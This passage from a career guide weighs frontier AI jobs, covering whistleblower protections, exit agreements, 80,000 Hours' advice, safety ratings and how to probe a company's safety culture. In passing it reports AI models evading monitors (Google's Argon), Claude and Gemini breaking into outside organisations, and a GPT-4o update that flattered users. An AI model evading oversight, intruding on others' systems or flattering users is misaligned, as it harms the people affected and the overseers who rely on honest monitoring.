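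This may cost her less than she fears. If she has $4 million in shares, 90% of them locked, and her criticism lowers the price by 2% until she can sell, she loses $72,000. All the shareholders together lose $26 billion if the company is worth about $1.3 trillion, as it was at the end of its first day. Her colleagues' losses might trouble her more than her own. But the 2% fall is a guess, and the shares rose when Anthropic announced its training delay.

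An evaluator who knows that an unreleased model has failed a serious test may also have to keep her shares until the result is public, and take the loss if the price falls. It is generally illegal to trade on important information that the public doesn't have, or to set up a 10b5-1 plan while holding it. One advantage of the plans, according to Mint, is that managers can discuss sensitive matters more openly with staff whose sales are already fixed, which would benefit safety teams.

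Listing also brings Anthropic under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee who believed Anthropic had misled investors about a safety problem could use this protection, as staff at Google, Meta and SpaceX already can. It wouldn't cover an employee who reported a dangerous plan that the company had described honestly to investors.

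### What protects staff who speak

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "Right to Warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws are too weak because they mostly cover illegal acts, and many AI risks involve nothing illegal. They asked companies to support open criticism, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against people who raise concerns about risk. They also asked companies not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. The letter had no legal force, and this last request is still the hardest to satisfy because companies want to protect their secrets.

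California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. METR's guide to the new rules (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the law's main parts, along with reporting and transparency. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for warning the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter, or use a contract to prevent the warning. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

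The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Evaluators and safeguards engineers should qualify, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not. The law doesn't protect a report to a journalist or a post on X. The danger also has to be catastrophic, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind's staff in London may have to rely on British law instead.

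SB 53 helps safety staff most when their employer has made precise promises, because a large developer that ignores its own published safety framework breaks the law. An evaluator could report the company for releasing a model that exceeded a limit in its framework, but xAI's framework no longer contains any numerical limits.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would reach further. It would protect people across the country who report serious dangers or security weaknesses in AI, and stop employers from using contracts to remove that protection. Sponsors from both parties introduced it in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, but Congress does not appear to have passed it, so candidates shouldn't rely on it.

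Company whistleblowing policies vary widely. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight developers, and these are some of its marks, out of 10:

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Range of people protected | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of finding the policy | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
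| Information on reporting outside the company | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

DeepSeek and Z.ai both scored zero. The top three companies received almost the same overall mark, but for different reasons. OpenAI's policy was easy to read but covered too few kinds of people, while Anthropic's covered everyone the institute thought it should but was not public. In December 2025 Transformer reported that Anthropic was preparing to publish it. *AI Companies*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), still lists only OpenAI's policy as public, which may be out of date. AIWI also found that none of the six companies it checked published what happened to the whistleblowing reports they received. The Information reported that at least one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication.

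An Anthropic employee said in 2024 that staff could report breaches of the safety framework anonymously through an outside platform, even after leaving, and could log in again to answer questions. The reports went to McCandlish, who was then responsible for the framework. Anyone who distrusted him could go to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. A reader objected that this was a poor route for a complaint about the chief executive, and the employee agreed to suggest adding another board member.

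Even a good policy may not protect someone from dismissal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, says the company dismissed him in 2024 after he gave the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said he had leaked information. Outsiders can't tell whether the company had a fair reason to dismiss him, or to dismiss the three researchers it let go this autumn.

Staff have some protection when they speak out together. Companies would find it very hard to punish the more than 1,100 people who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, because they could not easily replace so many employees. Signing was safer still at Anthropic, where Amodei signed too. But the letter does not protect an evaluator who later objects alone to one model. Fortune did not list xAI among the signatories' employers.

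### Papers to read before signing

A candidate should ask for the standard exit agreement before she accepts the job, because OpenAI's staff generally learned of theirs too late to negotiate. She needs to know whether she would have to sign it to keep what she had already earned, and whether she could tell people about it. If the company won't show her the document, she can ask it to state in her offer letter that her vested pay will never depend on promising to stay silent.

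A lawyer should review the share plan and any company documents it refers to. OpenAI's power to cancel shares was partly in its incorporation papers, where few employees would have looked. The lawyer should check whether the company can buy back vested shares, at what price, and whether former employees can sell on the same terms as current ones. At a listed company, the candidate should also read the trading policy, particularly if her job will give her early knowledge of bad test results.

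Her confidentiality agreement will probably restrict her more than any non-disparagement clause. It should allow her to speak to regulators and to describe a danger in general terms without revealing how a model works. She should compare it with the whistleblowing policy, which ought to cover contractors and former employees and let her report concerns without going through her own managers.

She can also save six months' living expenses, so that when she leaves she will find it easier to turn down a payment for her silence.

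## How career advisers' guidance has changed

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* already recommended having at least 6 to 12 months of living expenses saved so that employees could afford to leave. The non-profit has since revised that review once, in August 2024. Its job board also directs people to particular vacancies, so its opinion of a company can affect who applies there.

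### The 2023 review and the 2024 revision

The 2023 review from 80,000 Hours named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the top companies and called them "reasonably inclined towards safety". It did not rank them. Some of the people its staff had consulted held strong but conflicting opinions about which was best. When 80,000 Hours reposted the review on a forum, a reader asked how an engineer should choose. The author had no confident answer, but agreed that even a good list of considerations would help.

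Staff decided to revise the review in May 2024 because events over the previous year had made them more concerned about these companies. The verdict remained "it's complicated", but much of the text below it changed.

| | 2023 review | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Leading companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | The same three and Meta, with Mistral and xAI as contenders |
| Differences between them | No ranking; Meta and other big technology firms probably worse choices | Specific concerns about OpenAI; Meta had not acknowledged catastrophic risk |
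| Roles endorsed | Safety research, safety policy, information security | Much the same |
| Roles to avoid without great trust in the company | Making the training of very large models more efficient, marketing, commercialisation, fundraising | Most jobs outside safety, including product, design, sales and operations |
| When to leave | When leaving starts to seem right | When the work seems harmful; also act if the company changes the role so that it no longer does what one joined to do |

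Smaller edits also made the guidance more cautious. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2023 that "many" roles had a high potential to reduce risk, but changed this to "some" in 2024. It replaced the first drawback on its list, that the jobs were hard to get, with the risk of speeding up the development of systems that could cause extreme harm. It also removed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance from the list of advantages. It still thought an employee could become part of a company's "conscience", but warned that this probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining.

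The revision also came close to ranking companies. It advised people worried about catastrophe to prefer companies that acknowledge the danger and have teams working on it, and it cited scores from AI Lab Watch, a website that rates companies' safety practices. Those scores put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third, with Meta far behind.

The concerns about OpenAI arose from the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, the company's effort to escape control by its non-profit, and the collapse of Superalignment. All three had been in the news, but were also evidence of how OpenAI behaves.

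80,000 Hours made one exception to its worry about irresponsible companies. It guessed that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the employer is.

The review has hardly changed since. In September 2026 it still listed the leading companies "as of summer 2024" and described LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist, many months after he had left. Staff had extended the account of OpenAI's restructuring into 2025 and linked to the posts by Carlsmith and Shlegeris. But the review did not mention that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, that Grok had produced sexualised images, or that several companies' models had broken into outside organisations. Its outdated information also made Meta look worse, since Meta now tests its models for loss of control. Someone who relied on the review would judge OpenAI by its worst year and have very little information about the other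 companies.

### The experts behind the review

In its first survey, 80,000 Hours asked the 22 people it thought would be best informed about jobs that advance AI capabilities whether someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should be open to such jobs or avoid them. Eleven replied. Staff had deliberately invited people with a range of views, so the number of answers on each side would not show what most experts think. Two follow-up surveys also informed the 2024 revision, which doesn't identify the people asked in them or give their number.

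One dispute was about how much a single person speeds up AI. A respondent argued that one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to the field's research, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021. The respondent added that what she learns might make her a leader in safety research. The fraction is probably too small for a frontier company, because most of those authors don't work on the strongest models. If, hypothetically, 300 people do the research that matters most for progress, she adds 1/300, or 20 times as much.

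The respondent also believed that bringing powerful AI closer does little harm to safety at present. Even at 1/6,000, someone who disagrees might reject the argument. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people could use it to justify unethical work, but doesn't rule it out.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from May 2026, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd said that much of the disagreement about working at these companies is mostly due to how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Those who think a catastrophe is very likely and alignment research is hopeless see an indefinite pause as the only option. They would set *r* in the formula near zero at every company, so the choice of company would matter little to them. People who think that humanity will probably get through and that nobody can stop AI development are much keener on these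 jobs.

### The dispute over OpenAI's place on the job board

In July 2024 a critic publicly asked 80,000 Hours to remove every OpenAI vacancy from its job board. The critic cited OpenAI's broken promise of computing power, its secret exit agreements, a former director's account of Altman misleading the board, and warnings from people who had left. The critic accepted that some people might still do useful work at OpenAI, but argued that this would take unusual skill and a good understanding of the company, so a public job board was a poor way to find them. The critic also argued that OpenAI could recruit its own security engineers and should have to earn back trust through a major sacrifice, such as Altman's departure.

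The manager of the job board had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, but thought a job at an organisation with a bad mission could still be worth doing. About a month earlier, the board had stopped listing OpenAI jobs that were only loosely related to safety, but kept those in information security and direct safety work. Its listings for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also had a note linking to the review.

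The critic then asked how anyone would know if OpenAI labelled ordinary product work "alignment", and estimated a 60% chance that one current vacancy was mostly capabilities work. The manager relied largely on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, which he did not expect to be outright lies. He suggested he might stop listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal became less focused on safety.

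A candidate can apply the same test to any company, but it is slow. The Superalignment team lasted only ten months, so a team could open, hire people and close before failing the test. The test also doesn't suit security staff, who have good reasons not to publish.

Another participant argued that anybody who needs a job board to discover OpenAI is unlikely to contribute much there, so the listing mainly gives the company the benefit of 80,000 Hours' reputation. The first claim is weak, because an experienced security engineer may know all about OpenAI without knowing that it has a vacancy where she could reduce catastrophic risk. The concern about reputation is more serious, because the board described its jobs as handpicked, and people skimming it could easily take a listing as approval of the employer.

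80,000 Hours kept listing safety jobs but rewrote its disclaimers. By March 2026, its page about OpenAI expressed concern about the company's safety record and did "not recommend almost any roles" there. 80,000 Hours made an exception for safety, policy and security jobs, which it said could be extremely important if OpenAI creates AGI in the next decade. The job board's manager had not included policy among the exceptions he named in 2024, so the board may have started listing more kinds of jobs even as the warning became stronger. In June, 80,000 Hours also stated as a general rule that a listing endorses the role and not the organisation.

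This policy implies that *p* is high at OpenAI and that *r* is large enough in a few jobs there to make them worth taking. The critic's main objection was about *r*, and the departures since 2024 have strengthened it.

### What 80,000 Hours advised in 2026

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. This was the largest recent change to the board, and it was unrelated to any company's conduct. The reason was that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.3-Codex had improved faster than the author expected, which made work on transformative AI look far more valuable by comparison.

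Shorter timelines also weaken one argument for joining a frontier company. In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought that skills and connections were probably the biggest benefit of such a job for a beginner. Todd now gives them somewhat less weight because people may have less time to use what they learn. He estimates that if a year of training makes someone 20% more productive, they need four or five years of work to make up for the year spent training. By the same calculation, someone who expected only two useful years afterwards would have to become 50% more productive.

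Todd thinks few people should plan for so short a time, because important work may continue after AGI arrives. He recommends a horizon of at least 5 or 10 years. In a separate interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described three possibilities: AGI around 2028 to 2030, a slower path on which AI begins to automate its own research in the early 2030s, or a plateau that could last decades. He thinks younger people should generally plan for the second, because they will be able to contribute more by then. A beginner can therefore still choose a company partly for what she would learn there, but she should expect to use that knowledge sooner than a beginner in 2023 would have expected to.

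Todd still says that whether to join a frontier company at all is complicated. He told The Cognitive Revolution that these companies are among the best places in the world for alignment research, partly because staff there can build the results into products. He thinks most people should choose a company whose mission they share, since those who disagree with their employer tend to leave within a couple of years. He gave the example of OpenAI, where he said pretty much everyone especially concerned about safety had quit. That was an exaggeration, since Robinson and others were still there.

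Todd would nevertheless like some worried people to work at every leading company, and he is frightened by the idea of a company that has none. These two pieces of advice are in tension. If most safety-minded people follow the first, they will gather at the companies that already agree with them, and the other companies will have only the few who can bear to work there.

He also tells people to question their motives when they conclude that the most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays very well. He wants them to have a concrete plan and a reason to carry it out there rather than elsewhere. They should also tell friends who are willing to criticise them, preferably in writing, what they will do if certain things happen. Neither version of the review is as specific about when to leave.

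80,000 Hours has also begun to advise people who already work at AI companies. Its page *What should you do next?*, which accompanies a video about OpenAI, is partly for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. It urges them to use their expertise and influence soon, before they lose it, and gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, and OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance work, is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. The last two examples describe what people did after leaving OpenAI, so they are weak evidence that staying there is worthwhile.

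### Advisers who reject every company, and others who distinguish

One forum post advises software engineers against working at any frontier AI company, even on safety. Its author argues that most safety work at these companies helps them build stronger models, or gives them an excuse to, without solving the hard problems of alignment.

The author also doubts that staff could raise the alarm at the critical moment. Companies will probably restrict the most important information to senior people, a whistleblower gets only one chance, and there may never be a single piece of evidence clear enough to convince outsiders. Coxon's resignation is a partial counterexample, since he drew enormous attention after only four months at Anthropic. But he warned about the industry's general direction and revealed no hidden danger, so his case doesn't show whether staff could convince outsiders of one.

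The post recommends asking which company would notice that its safety efforts were failing and stop building stronger models until it understood more. Its author thinks every major company fails this test. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026, but only for weeks, and neither promised to wait for a scientific advance.

The post is most persuasive about research that someone could do just as well elsewhere. It suggests policy groups such as RAND and evaluators such as METR, and 80,000 Hours recommends both too. 80,000 Hours also says that government institutes struggle to match companies' pay, which should make a good candidate harder to replace there. But the post offers no good substitute for work that only a company's own staff can do, such as switching on a monitor inside OpenAI.

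A later critic worried that 80,000 Hours' approval had encouraged idealistic researchers, who might have accepted academic salaries, to join companies instead, leaving fewer independent people to criticise the companies and advise governments. This loss is much the same whichever company a researcher joins, so it matters more to the decision to join one at all than to the choice between them.

Staff at Redwood Research distinguish between companies more than most advisers do. Together, Shlegeris's and Greenblatt's views favour Anthropic for someone with a good research idea, and a neglected company for someone who can get simple safeguards adopted.

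Other job boards also list jobs at these companies. In July 2026 the *Opportunities Board* on the Effective Altruism website advertised a safety policy job at Google DeepMind as having a direct high impact. The listing endorses that role but doesn't show what the board's editors think of Google.

### Advisers' ties to the companies

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses all this in a note to its current review, beside a link to one of Karnofsky's articles. The corresponding note in its 2023 review mentioned the funding but not the marriage.

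There are smaller ties as well. 80,000 Hours thanks Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, among others, for feedback on the current review. Anthropic's Claude sponsored the podcast episode in which Todd discussed whether to work at companies like Anthropic. Todd mentioned in that episode that Redwood Research has worked with Anthropic on a study of deceptive models.

None of this shows that anyone slanted their advice, and 80,000 Hours tells readers to investigate each company for themselves. But one omission in its review favours Anthropic. The review describes OpenAI's secret non-disparagement agreements but not Anthropic's, which became public in July 2024, a month before the revision appeared. Anthropic's were less harmful, and the authors may have finished that passage before the news broke, but the review still didn't mention them two years later.

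## How a candidate can check a company's safety culture

Since advisers' reviews go out of date, a candidate also has to investigate each company herself. She should start with public evidence, because it is quick to read and gives her specific things to ask about. She can then speak to people she might work with and to former employees.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its *AI Safety Index* about twice a year, and in early December its home page still listed the July 2026 edition. Last year's winter edition came out in December, so a new one may appear soon.

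For the July edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators grouped into six domains. The domains include how a company tests for dangerous capabilities, what harm its products have already done, and whether it has a plan for controlling much more capable AI. The institute also sent each company 35 questions, and five replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

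| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
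| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The top three companies have similar scores, with OpenAI 0.27 points ahead of Google DeepMind. If four experts graded each domain, and one had marked Google a full letter higher in every one, that gap would almost disappear. But no single grader could explain the gap between these three companies and xAI. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

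The overall score gives current harms as much weight as existential safety. A candidate who cares mainly about catastrophe could leave out current harms and information sharing and average the other four domains. Converting each letter grade to the lowest score that earns it (2.3 for a C+, for example) gives averages of 2.3 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.1 for Meta and 0.4 for xAI. These five companies rank in the same order as they do on the overall score.

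SaferAI, the non-profit that tested GLM-5.2, rates companies only on their published safety frameworks. It judges how well each company identifies risks, sets measurable limits, reduces the risks and makes someone responsible for them. The rating is most useful to a candidate who would work on the framework itself, but a company could score well by writing a good framework and then ignoring it.

AI Lab Watch, which 80,000 Hours cited in 2024, ranked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the same order as the Future of Life Institute's index. Its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, last updated the site in September 2025. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the index used SaferAI's indicators and evidence in one domain and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research in another.

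### What the grades leave out

Safety ratings depend mostly on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that its method may undervalue safety culture. It also can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. A security engineer therefore learns very little from the ratings about the work she would do.

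Meta's treatment of critics shows how far a company's conduct can differ from its written policies. The institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy 4.7 out of 10 this year, up from 2.2 in 2025, based on a public harassment policy and Meta's survey answers. But the institute's experts complained that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Anthropic has the highest score, 5.7, and has now published its policy, which it had kept private in 2025.

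A company can also get a low grade partly because it doesn't answer the survey. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't answer, though the sexualised images alone would have justified a low grade. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the institute's framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from removing its safeguards by retraining the model, which an open-weight developer can hardly do. But Mistral could have published a safety framework and answered the survey.

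The biggest gap is that the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its experts did not know about the attack on Hugging Face, the break-ins by Claude and Gemini, OpenAI's pauses or Anthropic's training delay. Those events are better evidence of how the companies behave under pressure than most of what the experts read.

### Costly acts and cheap ones

An act helps a candidate to judge a company only if careful companies are more likely to do it than careless ones. If she starts with some odds that a company is careful, she should update them like this:

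new odds = old odds × P(act | careful) / P(act | careless)

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. All five of the main companies in this comparison signed it, so a signature gives no reason to prefer one over another. A candidate would learn more by asking each company which auditor it has hired and what the auditor is allowed to see.

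Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported on an earlier voluntary framework, which followed a White House meeting in August with most of the same companies. That framework is even less useful to a candidate because its rules are private, so she can't compare a company's conduct with them.

Conditional promises are also easy to make. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis has also said he would support a pause. None of them offered to go first, and the Future of Life Institute points out that all of them wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

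Companies' promises to pause unilaterally have not lasted. The institute's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The finding about Google also weakens Shah's argument that Google's cautious promises are more reliable than its rivals'.

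A delayed launch is better evidence, but the reason for it matters. Suppose a candidate thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. She guesses that in a given year a careful company has a 40% chance of delaying a major model for safety, and a careless one 10%. If she sees a delay, she should be 80% confident that the company is careful. But if the delay followed a public accident, a careless company might have had a 30% chance of delaying too, so her confidence should rise only to 57%.

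For this reason, Anthropic's training delay, which Amodei said no incident had prompted, is stronger evidence of a good safety culture than OpenAI's August pause, though the delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Meta's longer delay is hard to judge because nobody outside the company knows what Meta was fixing.

Publishing a bad result can also hurt a company. Meta published Muse Spark's poor score on the Agentic Misalignment test, and Google reported that Argon could often evade its monitors. A careless company would be more likely to leave such results out, or to publish no report at all, as xAI did when it released Grok 4. This evidence will weaken as more laws require companies to publish.

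Anthropic made a different kind of sacrifice when it lost a Pentagon contract. According to the Future of Life Institute, it had refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is good evidence that its leaders will give up money to keep a limit they have set, though a limit may cover less than people expect. In June, an interviewer asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in a strike in Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

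### Whom to speak to, and what to ask

The best person to start with is the hiring manager, who knows what the company has promised the team. The candidate should then ask two or three team members the same questions without the manager present. She can then look for people who left in the past year or so, and ask first whether an exit agreement limits what they can say. Those who resigned in public are the easiest to find and probably the most critical, so she should also try to find someone who simply moved to another job. If the accounts conflict, she can go back to the manager before she signs.

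A candidate should ask when the team last stopped or delayed something. A good answer describes what went wrong, how long the delay lasted and who ordered it. A manager may not be able to name the model for confidentiality reasons, but can usually say, for example, that a test failed in the spring and the launch moved by two weeks.

The survey by the Future of Life Institute contains examples of less helpful answers. The institute asked companies whether they had held a full emergency drill in the past year. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies, and Z.ai ticked every box but gave no details. Only OpenAI described an event that an outsider could check, its withdrawal of the GPT-4o update that flattered users, but it did not say whether it had held a drill.

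A candidate should next find out who can overrule the safety team. Shah's account of Google DeepMind is a good answer, even though his team has no veto, because it makes clear who makes the final decision. Musk's reply that safety is everyone's job is a poor answer because it doesn't identify anyone who can stop a launch. According to the institute's experts, OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, so a candidate there should ask when they last did so.

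An answer about computing power should include numbers and dates, since the 20% promised to Superalignment came without a timetable. A manager who takes the question seriously should be able to say what the team has this quarter, who approves requests for more, and which request the company last refused. Companies are just as vague about staff. When the institute asked how many people worked on technical safety research, Z.ai said more than 10, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers.

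A candidate should ask who approves papers for publication and what the company last held back. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators need its approval to publish the results of pre-launch tests, and that it has the final say on what goes into its own safety reports. Google DeepMind also has the final say on its reports. An evaluator who wants to be able to publish unfavorable findings without the company's approval should know this before she accepts a job.

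A candidate should ask what happened to the last person who objected to a decision, but leave this question until people have relaxed, because it is the most awkward one. The best answer is about someone who still works there and can say what changed. If a manager at a company with thousands of employees says that nobody has ever objected, either people are afraid to speak or the manager doesn't hear their objections. The institute's standard for a good reporting culture includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A candidate can ask whether the company has ever run such a survey, and what share agreed.

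An unflattering answer is often more useful than a reassuring one. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing a recent model only after many OpenAI staff were already using it. It also said that no written policy required it to tell the authorities if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Both are bad practices, but an evaluator who hears such things in an interview learns what needs fixing and has some reason to believe the rest of what the manager says.

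### Warning signs from aviation and nuclear power

Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations. Researchers have studied nuclear plants, airports and aircraft carriers as "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with unusually few accidents. According to *Managing the Unexpected*, by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, staff at these organisations pay close attention to small failures, distrust simple explanations and watch what is happening instead of relying on the plan. They also prepare to recover from surprises, and in a crisis they let the person who knows most about the problem decide, regardless of rank.

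In such organisations, a near miss is a sign that something is wrong. A company that takes it as proof that its protections work is more likely to have a real accident later. Google's claim that its safety checks worked as intended during Gemini's break-ins is a warning sign of this kind.

Familiar labels can also hide danger. NASA treated damage to the space shuttle Columbia as a routine maintenance problem, and in 2003 the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth. Among AI companies, Meta called Apollo's tests artificial, and Anthropic attributed its break-ins to misconfigured tests. Both descriptions may be accurate. A candidate can ask whether anyone outside the team checked these descriptions and what the company changed afterwards.

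These signs are an imperfect guide to safety at an AI company. Most of the research looks back at famous successes and disasters, so it doesn't show how often companies with bad habits later fail. Nuclear operators also run machines they know well, under regulators who can shut them down, while an AI company changes its product every few months and mostly sets its own rules. It may not have a series of small accidents to learn from before a large one.

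Companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars may be a closer comparison, since they also build new things quickly and their mistakes have serious consequences. They often have a separate testing team, sometimes larger than the design team, that tries to find as many serious faults as possible. Senior managers review the team's evidence before a launch. A candidate can ask whether evaluators get credit for finding a problem or for clearing a model on time.

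A candidate shouldn't expect to change a bad culture quickly. Genesis Health System, a hospital group in Iowa that adopted methods from high-reliability organisations, reported a large fall in serious accidents over about eight years. Change could take longer at AI companies, which agree less than hospitals do on what counts as a failure.

### Two offers, and when to leave

Suppose an evaluator has offers from two companies, J and K. J has the better public rating. When she asked about delays, its hiring manager pointed to the company's policy, and a former employee said that managers usually refused the team's requests for computing power. K has a poor rating, but its manager described a three-week delay and said who had ordered it, and someone on the team gave her the same account.

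The candidate starts with even odds that a warning from her would change a decision, then multiplies those odds by her estimate of the strength of each piece of evidence. She estimates that *r*, the reduction in risk she would bring if the outcome depended on the company, is 20 if managers listen to her and 4 if they don't.

| | Company J | Company K |
|---|---|---|
| Public rating | × 1.5 | × 0.67 |
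| Manager's answer | × 0.5 | × 2 |
| Second conversation | × 0.5 | × 2 |
| Chance that managers would listen | 27% | 73% |
| Expected *r* | 8.4 | 15.6 |
| *p*, the chance that the company matters | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| *p* × *r* | 2.1 | 2.3 |

If everything else is equal, K is slightly better. But the multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and the manager at K may have told the team member what to say. Without the second conversation, the chance that managers would listen falls to 57% and *p* × *r* to 2.0, which makes J the better offer. So she calls someone who left K last year. He remembers the delay but adds that managers had ignored a similar warning a few months before. His account is more believable because it is mixed, and she accepts K's offer.

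Before her first day, while she has no shares or friends at the company, she writes down what would make her leave:

| What happens | What she will do |
|---|---|
| Managers launch a model against her team's written advice and give no reason | Write to the board, and leave if nobody answers within 30 days |
| The company drops the rule that her work depends on | Leave, unless an equally strict rule replaces it |
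| For two quarters running, her team gets less than half the computing power it was promised | Ask to move to another team, and leave if the company refuses |
| A manager tells her to hide a dangerous result from regulators or outside evaluators | Refuse, report it and leave |
| After a year, she can't name a decision that her work changed | Start looking for another job |

Some of these things have already happened at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and each is specific enough for a friend to check. A vaguer condition, such as "I'll leave if they stop caring about safety", would be much easier to explain away.

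Companies often weaken their rules in small steps, none of which seems worth resigning over. A candidate can therefore save the safety framework and the promises made to her, and compare later versions with the originals instead of with the previous version.

Leaving automatically could be a mistake, because a bad launch may be when her team needs her most, and the company might replace her with someone who objects less. She gives the list to two friends outside the industry. She agrees with them that she may take two weeks to argue for staying, unless a manager has told her to hide a result. They will ask what she has learned since writing the list that would have changed it.
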